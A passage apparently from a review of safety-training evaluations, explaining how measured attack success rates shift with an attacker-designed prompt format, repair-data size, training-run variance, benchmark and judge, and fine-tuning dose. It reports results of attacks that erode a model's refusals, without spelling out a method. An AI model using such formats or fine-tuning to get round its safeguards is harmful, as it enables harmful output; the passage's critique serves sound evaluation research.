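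The format can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the normal chat format, restoring part of the model's original weights left an attack success rate of 30.9 percent, while an SFT method that weights tokens differently left 6.3 percent. In the format the simulated attacker designed, restoring the weights had the lower rate, 2.3 percent compared with 5.9 percent.

Guo and colleagues' results also varied with the amount of repair data in a way that is hard to explain. The repaired model's ASR was 2.4 percent with 1,500 examples, 9.3 percent with 3,250 and 1.8 percent with 6,500. The test had 700 requests, so chance in the choice of requests can't easily account for a 7-point difference. Differences between training runs may be responsible. If so, a comparison based on one run of each method could favour either one.

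The measured ASR also depends on the harmful requests and the judge. After the same harmless mathematics training, Shang and colleagues' on-policy student had an ASR of 5.2 percent on the four main benchmarks, compared with 14.2 percent for the model with ordinary safety training. On requests from BeaverTails, scored by a different judge, their ASRs were 21.4 and 38.4 percent. The on-policy student was safer in both tests, but it appears to have kept nearly all its refusals only in the first.

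A test that fine-tunes a model on too few examples can also make a fragile model look durable. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that harmfulness changed little after a small number of fine-tuning examples, rose quickly as more were added, and then levelled off.

Reporting only the rise in harmful answers would also mislead. During later fine-tuning, Llama 3's harmful rate rose by less than 5 points when it had learned stock refusals with recovery training, compared with 38 points when it had learned stock refusals alone. But the model with recovery training started at 77.4 percent and ended at 82.0 percent, slightly above the other model's final rate of 79.8 percent.
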